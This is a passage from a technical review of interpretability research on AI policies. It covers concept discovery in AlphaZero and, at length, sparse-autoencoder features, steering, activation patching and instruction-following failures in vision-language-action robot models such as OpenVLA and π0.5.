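Early work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, also looked for concepts chosen in advance. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for human concepts such as king safety, using a conventional chess engine to label up to 100,000 positions per concept. They could decode many of these concepts but didn't test whether AlphaZero uses them. Later in training, AlphaZero's activations became less closely related to the engine's measure of threats. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar drift between the layers of another strong chess network. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate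 in deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't yet have. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction that involves as few of the network's units as possible and along which the activations are higher throughout the preferred line than in the worse lines. Other positions in which the same direction separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

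The researchers kept a direction found this way only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than activations from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

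| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The puzzles used before and after may also have differed in difficulty.

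The readout here is a set of chess positions, and no one has to name what they have in common. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop and later sacrifices the queen. Another example of the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what connects the two. A grandmaster who had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept solved two of four afterwards, so people may be able to learn something from a direction they can't describe.

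### Why a kitchen is harder than a board

All these studies benefited because the board shows the full state of the game, the rules are known, and a computer can play out a position with very little computation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) adds that chess has a complete list of legal moves, and that strong engines can check a network's choice in any position.

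A kitchen robot has none of these advantages. Its cameras don't show what is inside a closed cupboard or how full an opaque kettle is, so researchers can't label everything that might matter to its plan. A kitchen also isn't divided into squares, so researchers have to decide which objects, places and movements a probe should cover.

The effects of a robot's actions are equally uncertain. In Sokoban, a push moves a box exactly one square, but a mug pushed by a robot may slide or tip over, depending on its weight, its contents and the friction of the worktop. Jenner and colleagues could remove a chess piece and know which moves were still legal, and they could have used an engine to find the best one. Researchers who move a mug a few centimetres have no comparable way to determine what the robot should do next.

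Testing is also much slower on a real robot. At one minute per attempt, the 24,000 edits that Taufeeque and colleagues tested in Sokoban would take 400 hours, plus the time to put everything back in place between attempts. A simulated kitchen would be faster, but its images and physics are only approximate, so the robot might form a different plan in a real one.

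## OpenVLA and π0.5: naming features by what the robot does

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) connected features inside a robot policy with events, such as grasping a bowl or letting go of it, using an exact record of where the robot's arm went and when. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models (VLAs). VLAs are robot policies that follow written instructions. Most start out as models that generate text about images, and their developers then train them on recordings of robots.

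### Two ways to produce a movement

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and is built around the language model Llama 2. It still outputs tokens, but 256 rarely used ones now stand for movements. Each action consists of seven of these tokens: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The range of each movement is divided into 256 bins, one per token. If the range is −1 to 1, for example, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and a movement of 0.300 becomes 0.301, the centre of its bin. OpenVLA generates the seven tokens one after another, so an error in one can affect the next.

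π0.5 has two parts. The backbone, a vision-language model called PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, draws on the backbone's results at every layer and produces an action chunk, a sequence of up to 50 commands at once. It does so by flow matching:

1. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated chunk a with random noise ε to get x = (1 − t) · ε + t · a, where t is between 0 and 1.
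2. The expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, from x, t and the backbone's activations.
3. To produce a new movement, the expert starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small step in the predicted direction until t reaches 1.

Suppose the chunk contains a single number, the right movement is 3 cm and the noise is −1. The direction is then 4, and ten steps of 0.4 go from −1 to 3. If every prediction is 1% too large, the arm ends up 0.04 cm too far. In OpenVLA, a small error usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens have almost the same score, the error can change which one is chosen, and their bins may be far apart.

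Researchers mostly test these policies in LIBERO, a simulation in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four standard suites of ten tasks each. One suite varies the objects' positions, another varies the objects themselves, a third varies the goal, and the fourth has longer tasks with several steps. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then count each attempt as a success or a failure. Recent policies rarely fail, and *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 97.6%.

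### Neurons that still favour words

The first attempts to interpret VLAs used the vocabulary left over from language training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the neurons in feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each neuron i adds a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength fᵢ that depends on the input x:

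output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Multiplying wᵢ by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron promotes, much as the logit lens does for a whole activation. In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the top tokens for one neuron included "tough", "strength" and "toughness". Another neuron promoted given names such as "javier" and "jorge". Recognisable patterns were about as common as in the original PaliGemma, so training on robot data had left most of them intact. But a neuron for given names is unlikely to help move an arm, so these word associations could be left over from before the robot training.

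Häon and colleagues set groups of neurons to a fixed strength while OpenVLA worked on LIBERO's long tasks. The gripper moved 28% further on average when they set "fast" neurons than when they set "slow" ones, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on how many neurons they set and at what strength.

The researchers used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, on a real arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at three different heights, all with the same instruction. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but activating "high" neurons made little difference. In a second task, where the robot didn't carry out the predicted movements, "slow" neurons reduced the speed of those movements and "fast" neurons again had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model's normal movements may already count as high and fast.

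Jin and colleagues tried the same method on π0.5, using neurons for "red" and "yellow" with a robot told to approach coloured chips. The results overlapped with those for random vectors. The method also can't be applied to the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces the movement. The action expert's activations have 1,024 numbers and the backbone's token vectors have 2,048, so they can't be multiplied together.

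In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which don't need a vocabulary, to predict from OpenVLA's activations how the vector representing the scene would change over later steps. Over 30 steps, the best probes accounted for 52–67% of the variance in the change, more than probes that received only the current scene vector. This may not mean that OpenVLA models its surroundings, because much of the change comes from the arm's own movement and the activations also contain the command the robot is about to carry out. The predicted change is also an unnamed vector. Molinari and colleagues proposed splitting it into readable features with an SAE, but they didn't train one.

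### From the gripper's path to a list of features

Khan and colleagues had applied an SAE to a VLA in 2025. According to Jin and colleagues, Khan's team found steering directions by comparing inputs that call for different actions, so the team had to choose the behaviour first. Jin and colleagues wanted to score every feature without choosing a behaviour or watching videos of each feature.

They ran both policies 50 times on each LIBERO task and trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers. Each SAE represents an activation with about 64 features from a dictionary of 32,768 for OpenVLA, 2,048 for π0.5's backbone and 1,024 for its action expert.

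The next step uses only the gripper's path. An algorithm approximates the path with straight lines, using as few corner points as possible while keeping the lines within a fixed distance of the real path. If the gripper moves down to a bowl, lifts it, carries it sideways and lowers it onto a plate, the corners fall roughly where one movement ends and the next begins. These corners are called keyframes, and an episode had four to seven on average, depending on the suite.

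The gripper may grasp one object and release another in almost the same place, so position alone doesn't identify an event. The researchers represent each keyframe as a vector that combines the surrounding camera images, the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open, and how far the episode has progressed. They group similar keyframes within each task and count a group as an event if it appears in at least half of the episodes. For OpenVLA, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a short description of each event, but the scoring doesn't use these descriptions.

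The researchers then compare each feature's activity around an event with three templates. The "pulse" template is highest at the event itself:

q(δ) = 1 − |δ| / (w + 1)

Here δ is the number of steps from the event and w, the number of steps considered on either side, is 5. The "step up" template is −1 before the event and +1 from then on, and "step down" is the reverse. The researchers subtract each template's mean, scale it to length 1 and compare it with the feature's activity z around the event at time t:

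score = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ))

With only one step on either side, four features might score as follows.

| Activity before, during and after the event | Pulse | Step up | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first feature might detect the moment of contact, and the second might represent that the gripper is now holding something. The fourth is the most active but scores zero because it doesn't change. For each event and episode, the researchers keep the best template's score, then average these scores over episodes and events.

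To test a high-scoring feature, they multiply its strength by a factor α and add only the resulting difference to the original activation:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

D is the SAE's decoder, z is the list of feature strengths and z′ is the edited list. Suppose h is (3.0, 4.2), the SAE reconstructs it as (3.0, 4.0), and each number has its own feature. Removing the first feature and using the reconstruction would give (0, 4.0). The formula gives (0, 4.2) because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

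### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

That missing part can matter a lot. Before editing anything, Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the robot run. This is a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change its next inputs.

| Part of the model | Variance reconstructed | Success without the SAE | Success with the SAE |
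|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' outputs. The continuous output of π0.5 can absorb small errors, but in OpenVLA a small error in an early layer can lead to the wrong action bin, and such errors add up as the robot moves. In most failed attempts, the commands shrank to almost zero and the arm stopped. The cameras then kept showing the same scene, so the policy kept producing the same tiny commands.

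Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found that inserting an SAE at any layer except the last reduced OpenVLA's success to 0%. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous numbers, still succeeded about 80% of the time with an SAE in place. This supports the explanation, although the variant differs from OpenVLA in other ways.

Some errors can still make a policy with continuous output fail. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions of an action chunk before applying the SAE, the success rate fell from 90% to 3%, even though the SAE reconstructed over 95% of the variance. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The share of variance reconstructed is therefore a poor measure of whether an SAE has kept the information the robot needs.

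### Removing and amplifying single features

Jin and colleagues removed features one at a time by setting α to 0. They compared the features with the highest event scores to those most active near events, those most active overall, and random ones. The table shows the average success rate for three of the nine layers they edited.

| Part of the model | No edit | Highest event score | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
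|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity was a better guide to its importance than the strength of that activity. In π0.5, timing was no better a guide than strength. Single features hardly mattered in the model's backbone, but removing almost any highly active feature from its action expert stopped the robot from completing its task.

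A drop in success after removing a feature also doesn't confirm the feature's name. If a feature stands for grasping a particular bowl, removing it should lower success more on the task with that bowl than on others. Jin and colleagues tested 30 features from each model on the task that had suggested them and on a different one. Success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other in OpenVLA, and by 24.0 and 26.9 points in the action expert. The features probably represent movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or lifting.

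SAE features were only somewhat more effective than other directions at changing the robot's success rate. With a milder edit to the action expert, suppressing the chosen feature reduced success from 99% to 77%, while equally large changes along directions found without an SAE reduced it to between 79.5% and 90.5%. The chosen features also depended on the SAE's random seed, and at most two of the top five matched between any two SAEs. A name therefore applies only to a feature in one SAE, as with the DINOv2 features that changed from run to run.

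Amplifying features produced more specific effects. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and the robot still completed the task in all 20 attempts. A second feature added 6.1 cm in another task, but it was picked at random, not by its event score. In later tests, a high-scoring feature raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm, and another raised a milk carton no more than a random feature did.

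The team fine-tuned π0.5 to make a real robot approach either red or yellow chips, depending on the instruction. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper further from the requested chips, while edits to earlier layers had less consistent effects. The researchers couldn't reliably control which colour the robot approached. They kept the edits small because success in simulation dropped abruptly within a narrow range of α, and a badly chosen value could make a real arm swing dangerously. That sensitivity would also be a problem for anyone using steering as a safeguard.

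### Naming features from video

Another approach is to start with a feature and look for the events that coincide with its activity. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, plotted each feature's activity below the camera images from an episode, looked for a pattern, and checked whether it recurred in other episodes. They considered 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable. One feature in π0.5's backbone was active whenever the gripper was directly above an object it was about to grasp, and another was active while the robot was carrying something.

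The researchers also classified features as general or "memorised", meaning specific to an episode, a scene or a narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier on four statistics: how many episodes a feature is active in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets. The classifier labelled 97% of the features in π0.5's backbone as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, compared with 89% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection of demonstrations. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four statistics, along with three others, to compare different kinds of robot model.

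A feature that recognises one particular tabletop would count as memorised, so these figures don't show that π0.5 replays memorised movements. The researchers also left ambiguous cases out of the classifier's training data. They consider the comparison between datasets more meaningful than the percentages themselves.

Steering supported the names of two general features. When Swann and colleagues added the direction for being above an object, the robot moved to the object and hovered without grasping it. When they added the direction for carrying, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. They tested each feature on only three tasks, but the robot behaved as the names implied it would, which is stronger evidence for the names than a drop in task success would be.

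Both features are in the backbone, where Jin and colleagues found that removing single features made almost no difference. The two results are compatible because a feature can change a movement without being necessary for it. Removing a feature takes away only its current contribution, which other features may replace, while Swann and colleagues added a strong signal at every position.

### Features with several dimensions

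A gripper can be open, closed or anything in between, and an ordinary SAE may split this range into several features with nothing to show that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), from October, replaces single directions with small blocks of them:

ĥ = Σ_g z_g · D_g

A block g might have three directions, stored in D_g, and three numbers, stored in z_g. The numbers are all zero unless the block is among the strongest for that activation. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and the ratios between its numbers indicate which version it is. A gripper feature could be (3, 4, 0) for an open gripper and (4, 3, 0) for a half-closed one, with a length of 5 in both cases. These blocks resemble the groups of archetypes that Fel and colleagues proposed for DINOv2.

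In one test, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the activation for the object's name so that the robot would choose another. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 attempts when the edits used blocks, compared with 75.0% when they used features from a standard SAE. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 SAE features, but each block contains three numbers, so blocks allowed finer adjustments. Standard SAEs did better in some other tests. When the researchers edited image positions, SAE features reproduced 97% of the effect of activation patching in new scenes, compared with 85% for ordinary blocks, although the SAE edits used more features.

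The amount of training data may matter as much as the type of feature. These SAEs and blocks learned from about 52 million activations recorded in 45,344 episodes, whereas Jin and colleagues used a few hundred simulated episodes for each SAE. Smaller datasets could explain some of the weak or inconsistent effects in earlier studies.

### What the gripper's path leaves out

A mug can slip out of a closed gripper while the arm continues in a straight line. The path has no corner there, so Jin and colleagues' method doesn't create a keyframe. The camera images would show the mug falling, but the method uses only images around keyframes. A feature that responds to slipping could therefore get a low score even if it is important. The same is true if the policy switches its attention to another object without changing course. Jin and colleagues suggest adding keyframes based on object movement,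 contact and force.

VLAs do seem to represent some of these events. The October study found a block in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers retrained the model so that it didn't learn from the moments in DROID when this block was active, about 1.4% of the training tokens. When they deliberately closed the gripper too early, the retrained model took several times as long to reopen it (the paper's table and text give different times), but it still completed ordinary tasks. They had found the block using recordings of their own robot, so they already had examples of the failure they were looking for.

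An event that the path captures can still have more than one explanation. A detour around a hot cup produces the same keyframes as a detour around a fragile one. Similarly, a feature that becomes active as the gripper reaches a bowl could represent the bowl or its usual location in training. Grant and colleagues point out that editing a single feature can't distinguish the two, because objects and their locations vary together in the training data. They instead copied activations from one task into another where the objects were in different places.

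## π0.5 and GR00T: instructions that are encoded but do not choose the action

A robot that picks up the ketchup when told to may be following the instruction, or it may have learned to pick up the ketchup whenever it sees this arrangement of groceries. A researcher can tell these apart by keeping the scene the same and asking for the milk instead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on four policies. π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, and GR00T also has a separate network for movement. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movement commands.

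Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains the original target and five other objects within reach. The researchers named each of the other five in turn and recorded which object the robot went for. They repeated the test on a real robot with two of the policies.

| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
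| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeed at least 98% of the time on this suite, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) had already described such failures and attributed them to biased datasets, from which a policy learns to repeat familiar behaviour in familiar scenes.

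The policies don't completely ignore language. In LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows several tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. In LIBERO-Object, success fell only from 98.2% to 64.9%. Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave π0.5 no instruction. It completed 31.6% of the Object episodes but 5.8% of the Goal episodes. But when they told it not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

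### The action lens

To see where a changed instruction affects the computation, Jiang and colleagues adapted the logit lens. Their action lens applies the policy's own final stage to the activations of an earlier layer. π0.5 builds a movement by starting from noise and adding a series of small steps, so the lens estimates what the movement would look like if the current step used this layer's output:

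â = x + Δ · R(h)

Here x is the partly finished movement, h is the activation after the chosen layer, R is the policy's normalisation and output matrix, and Δ is the size of the step. The researchers then compare the estimates for the new and original instructions, where d is the number of values in the movement:

D = (1/d) ‖â(new) − â(original)‖²

Suppose the movement is a single number, x is −1 and Δ is 0.1. If the layer's output reads as 4 under the original instruction, the estimate is −0.6. If it reads as 3 under the new instruction, the estimate is −0.7 and D is 0.01. A reading of 5 would also give a D of 0.01, though it shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. D therefore measures how much the instruction matters at that layer but doesn't show whether the arm turns towards the requested object.

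In all four models, sentences of random words generally produced the largest differences, followed by the names of other objects in the scene and then the names of absent objects. A random sentence doesn't describe any sensible movement, so a large D doesn't show that the model is following the instruction. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from replaying one successful episode per model with different instructions, and the robot never carried out the altered movements.

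The action lens also can't show why the model favours a movement, because each intermediate reading is itself a movement rather than a word. It can show that a layer already favours moving left, but the reason could be the milk, the ketchup or a habit learned in training.

### What the probes and attention show

Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the requested object from π0.5's and GR00T's activations, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. However, the probes received the activations at the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. Their accuracy shows that the models don't erase the name, but it doesn't show that the name reaches the part that controls the arm, or that the models have found the object in the image.

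The researchers then estimated how much each kind of input contributes, through attention, to the movement. Instruction tokens accounted for 26–28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. These shares are hard to interpret, because a short instruction can determine which object to pick up while the images provide all the other information. Image tokens in π0.5 can also pick up information from the instruction before they reach the action expert, and this measure would count that information as visual.

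In one example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce. They don't claim that this caused the error.

### Patching the effect of an instruction

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the layers where language affects the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, and deleting the instruction. They then copied activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one and measured how the prediction error changed.

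Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. The researchers therefore began with a cheaper approximation, attribution patching, and checked it on some of the layers:

effect ≈ (h_correct − h_altered) · g

The gradient g gives the change in error for a tiny change in each number of the activation. The approximation assumes that larger changes have proportional effects.

By this estimate, reversing a direction in the instruction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect, about the same as using a synonym in GR00T. GR00T's sensitivity to language was mostly in its early layers, while π0.5's was split between the earliest layers and some later ones.

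The approximation was reliable only for GR00T, where its correlation with exact patching was 0.95. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and for reversed directions, exact patching gave an effect with the opposite sign. The π0.5 results are therefore much less certain, except in the layers the researchers checked.

All the errors are also measured against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a policy that obeys will get a worse score because it departs from that demonstration. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show that language influences the policy, not that the policy understands it correctly. They used recorded data, so no robot acted on the altered instructions.

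### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues asked whether a policy's activations specify an object to reach for or a place to go. Their method, activation injection, applies activation patching throughout an episode. They record a policy's activations while it successfully performs task A. They then start task B, with its own scene and instruction, and overwrite the activations at every time step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they overwrite all 50 positions of the action chunk in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

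If the activations mean "pick up the bowl", the arm might find the bowl in the new scene. If they specify a path, it should go where the bowl used to be. To measure this, the researchers compare each command a with the commands from normal runs of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The override rate is the share of steps where Δ is positive, after excluding steps where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose task A always requires moving right, (1, 0), and task B always requires moving forwards, (0, 1).

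| Command after injection | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Δ | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | A |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| (0.70, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | tie |
| (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | B |

Two of the three steps that count resemble task A, so the override rate is 67%. Including the tie would make it 50%. Whether ties are included makes a large difference for some of the real policies.

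| Policy | Override rate | With ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

GR00T's 6.7% comes from a different measure, which compares the gripper's velocity instead of the full command. SmolVLA's 52.1% is an average over injections into two parts of the model. Injecting into its action expert, as in π0.5, gave 78.6%, while injecting into its vision-language model gave 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

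The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When the instruction was to put the toy in the bowl, injecting activations from the block-stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in all 26 attempts. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 attempts, and in the other eight the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

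The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it was during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, grasped once and released there. It closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

### How much of this is playback

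The injection may have made this outcome almost inevitable. π0.5's final layers feed directly into its commands, so overwriting them leaves the current scene very little influence. Grant and colleagues' own analysis makes this clear. If the recorded steps replace every predicted step, they add up to the recorded movement minus the recorded noise, and the result is

new movement = recorded movement + new noise − recorded noise

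Suppose the recorded movement was 3 cm and started from noise of −1, so the steps add up to 4. Adding the same steps to −1 again gives 3 cm, whatever the cameras show. In simulation, the team confirmed that reusing the noise reproduces the recorded commands exactly, and on the real arm they always reused it. Replaying the recorded motor commands would also have sent the arm to the old position 50 times out of 50.

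Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position when given the matching instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the late activations specify a movement in workspace coordinates, as one would expect just before the output, but not that the policy would choose those coordinates in a new scene.

Another objection is that injected activations are unlike any the policy normally produces. In one test at layer 16, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that contained 95% of natural activations. Grant and colleagues answer this objection fairly well by also injecting random vectors of the same size. These were at least as unusual, but their override rate was 45.5%, close to chance, and they made the real arm move incoherently. The content of the recording clearly matters. But a random vector contains no recorded movement, so this control can't distinguish a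 learned program from playback.

The override rate also stayed high when the researchers put the recorded steps in random order, falling only from 100% to 87% for π0.5 in a set of 54 episodes. When they compared whole paths instead, the arm's path was closer to task A's in 91% of LIBERO-Goal episodes but only 46% of episodes with long tasks.

Edits further from the output provide more evidence about what determines the task. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. This direction was the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 when they added a random direction instead and 139 when they gave the real instruction. An encoded instruction can therefore determine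 the action, at least when the scene allows several tasks and no other instruction competes with it.

### Moving the object without injecting anything

Moving the objects instead of changing the activations gives better evidence about coordinates. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five almost always closed it where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

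They also kept the scene fixed and requested a different object, as Jiang and colleagues had done. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training. For these three, the instruction affected the choice, but it selected a location from training instead of an object in view. In Jiang and colleagues' scenes, the original object may sometimes have stood where the requested object had been in training, which could explain some of π0.5's apparent tendency to go to the original object.

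Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which π0.5's instruction can reach the action expert. The instruction can reach it directly or through the image tokens, which take in information from the instruction that helps mark where the named object is. A stricter count, which excluded reaches that a remembered place could explain, left 29 successful reaches out of 200.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
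|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The model therefore uses the object's current position, but the direct route often overrides it. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference when the objects were in their usual places (199 of 200 reaches succeeded), because both routes led to the same place. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) also used activation patching to find that π0.5 stores spatial information about the task in its image tokens.

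This suggested a way to correct the movement while the policy is running. At each step, Zhang and colleagues calculate the predicted direction v with and without each route, which gives the contribution of the image route, v_image, and of the direct route, v_direct. They then use

v′ = v + a · v_image − b · v_direct

with b set to 1, which removes the direct contribution completely. In a larger test with moved objects, the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. *When Vision Overrides Language* had proposed amplifying the whole difference between running a policy with and without its instruction. In π0.5, that would strengthen the remembered place along with the useful signal.

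### Training data or architecture

Narrow training data is a plausible cause of these shortcuts. If the ketchup is always the target in one arrangement, a policy can succeed in training by recognising the arrangement. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's instruction activations varied mainly with the requested object before fine-tuning and mainly with the scene afterwards.

Grant and colleagues varied the amount of data by fine-tuning π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 episodes. Injection overrode the instructed task in all 54 test episodes for each version. This is weak evidence about the effect of narrow data, since all three versions learned the same ten tasks, and playback through the last layers should work however the policy was trained.

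A more relevant test would vary what a policy can learn from its training data. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used training scenes with several objects that the robot could pick up, where only the instruction determined the right one. After fine-tuning on 100 episodes per task, π0.5 was better than three other policies at reaching objects named by category or attribute, and it did almost as well with categories that weren't in the fine-tuning data. This shows that π0.5 can learn to use object names, although the study didn't examine how its activations changed.

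However, fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that attention from an object's name follows the object to a new position in π0.5 but not in π0 or π0-FAST. The difference existed before LIBERO fine-tuning, and all three models started from the same vision-language model. Their earlier robot training must therefore have preserved the ability in π0.5 or damaged it in the others.

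Architecture probably matters as well, but the comparisons so far don't isolate it. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes, but a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of attempts at the easy tasks and 41% at the hard ones. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the tasks or the training. Some policies output movements as discrete tokens, and *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing movements this way removes information about verbs, such as whether the robot is pushing or flipping something. The versions of π0.5 and GR00T discussed here output continuous commands, so this doesn't explain their mistakes.

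The architectures also spread information over an action chunk differently, which affects how researchers can interpret them. As described in the previous section, averaging over the chunk before applying an SAE reduced π0.5's success rate to almost zero. Grant and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other policies.

| Policy | Success with an SAE for each position | Success after averaging |
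|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

Part of the damage comes from replacing the original activations. When the researchers kept them and added only the SAE's edit, OpenVLA-OFT's success after averaging rose from 0% to 73% in a single test. They report no such test for π0.5.

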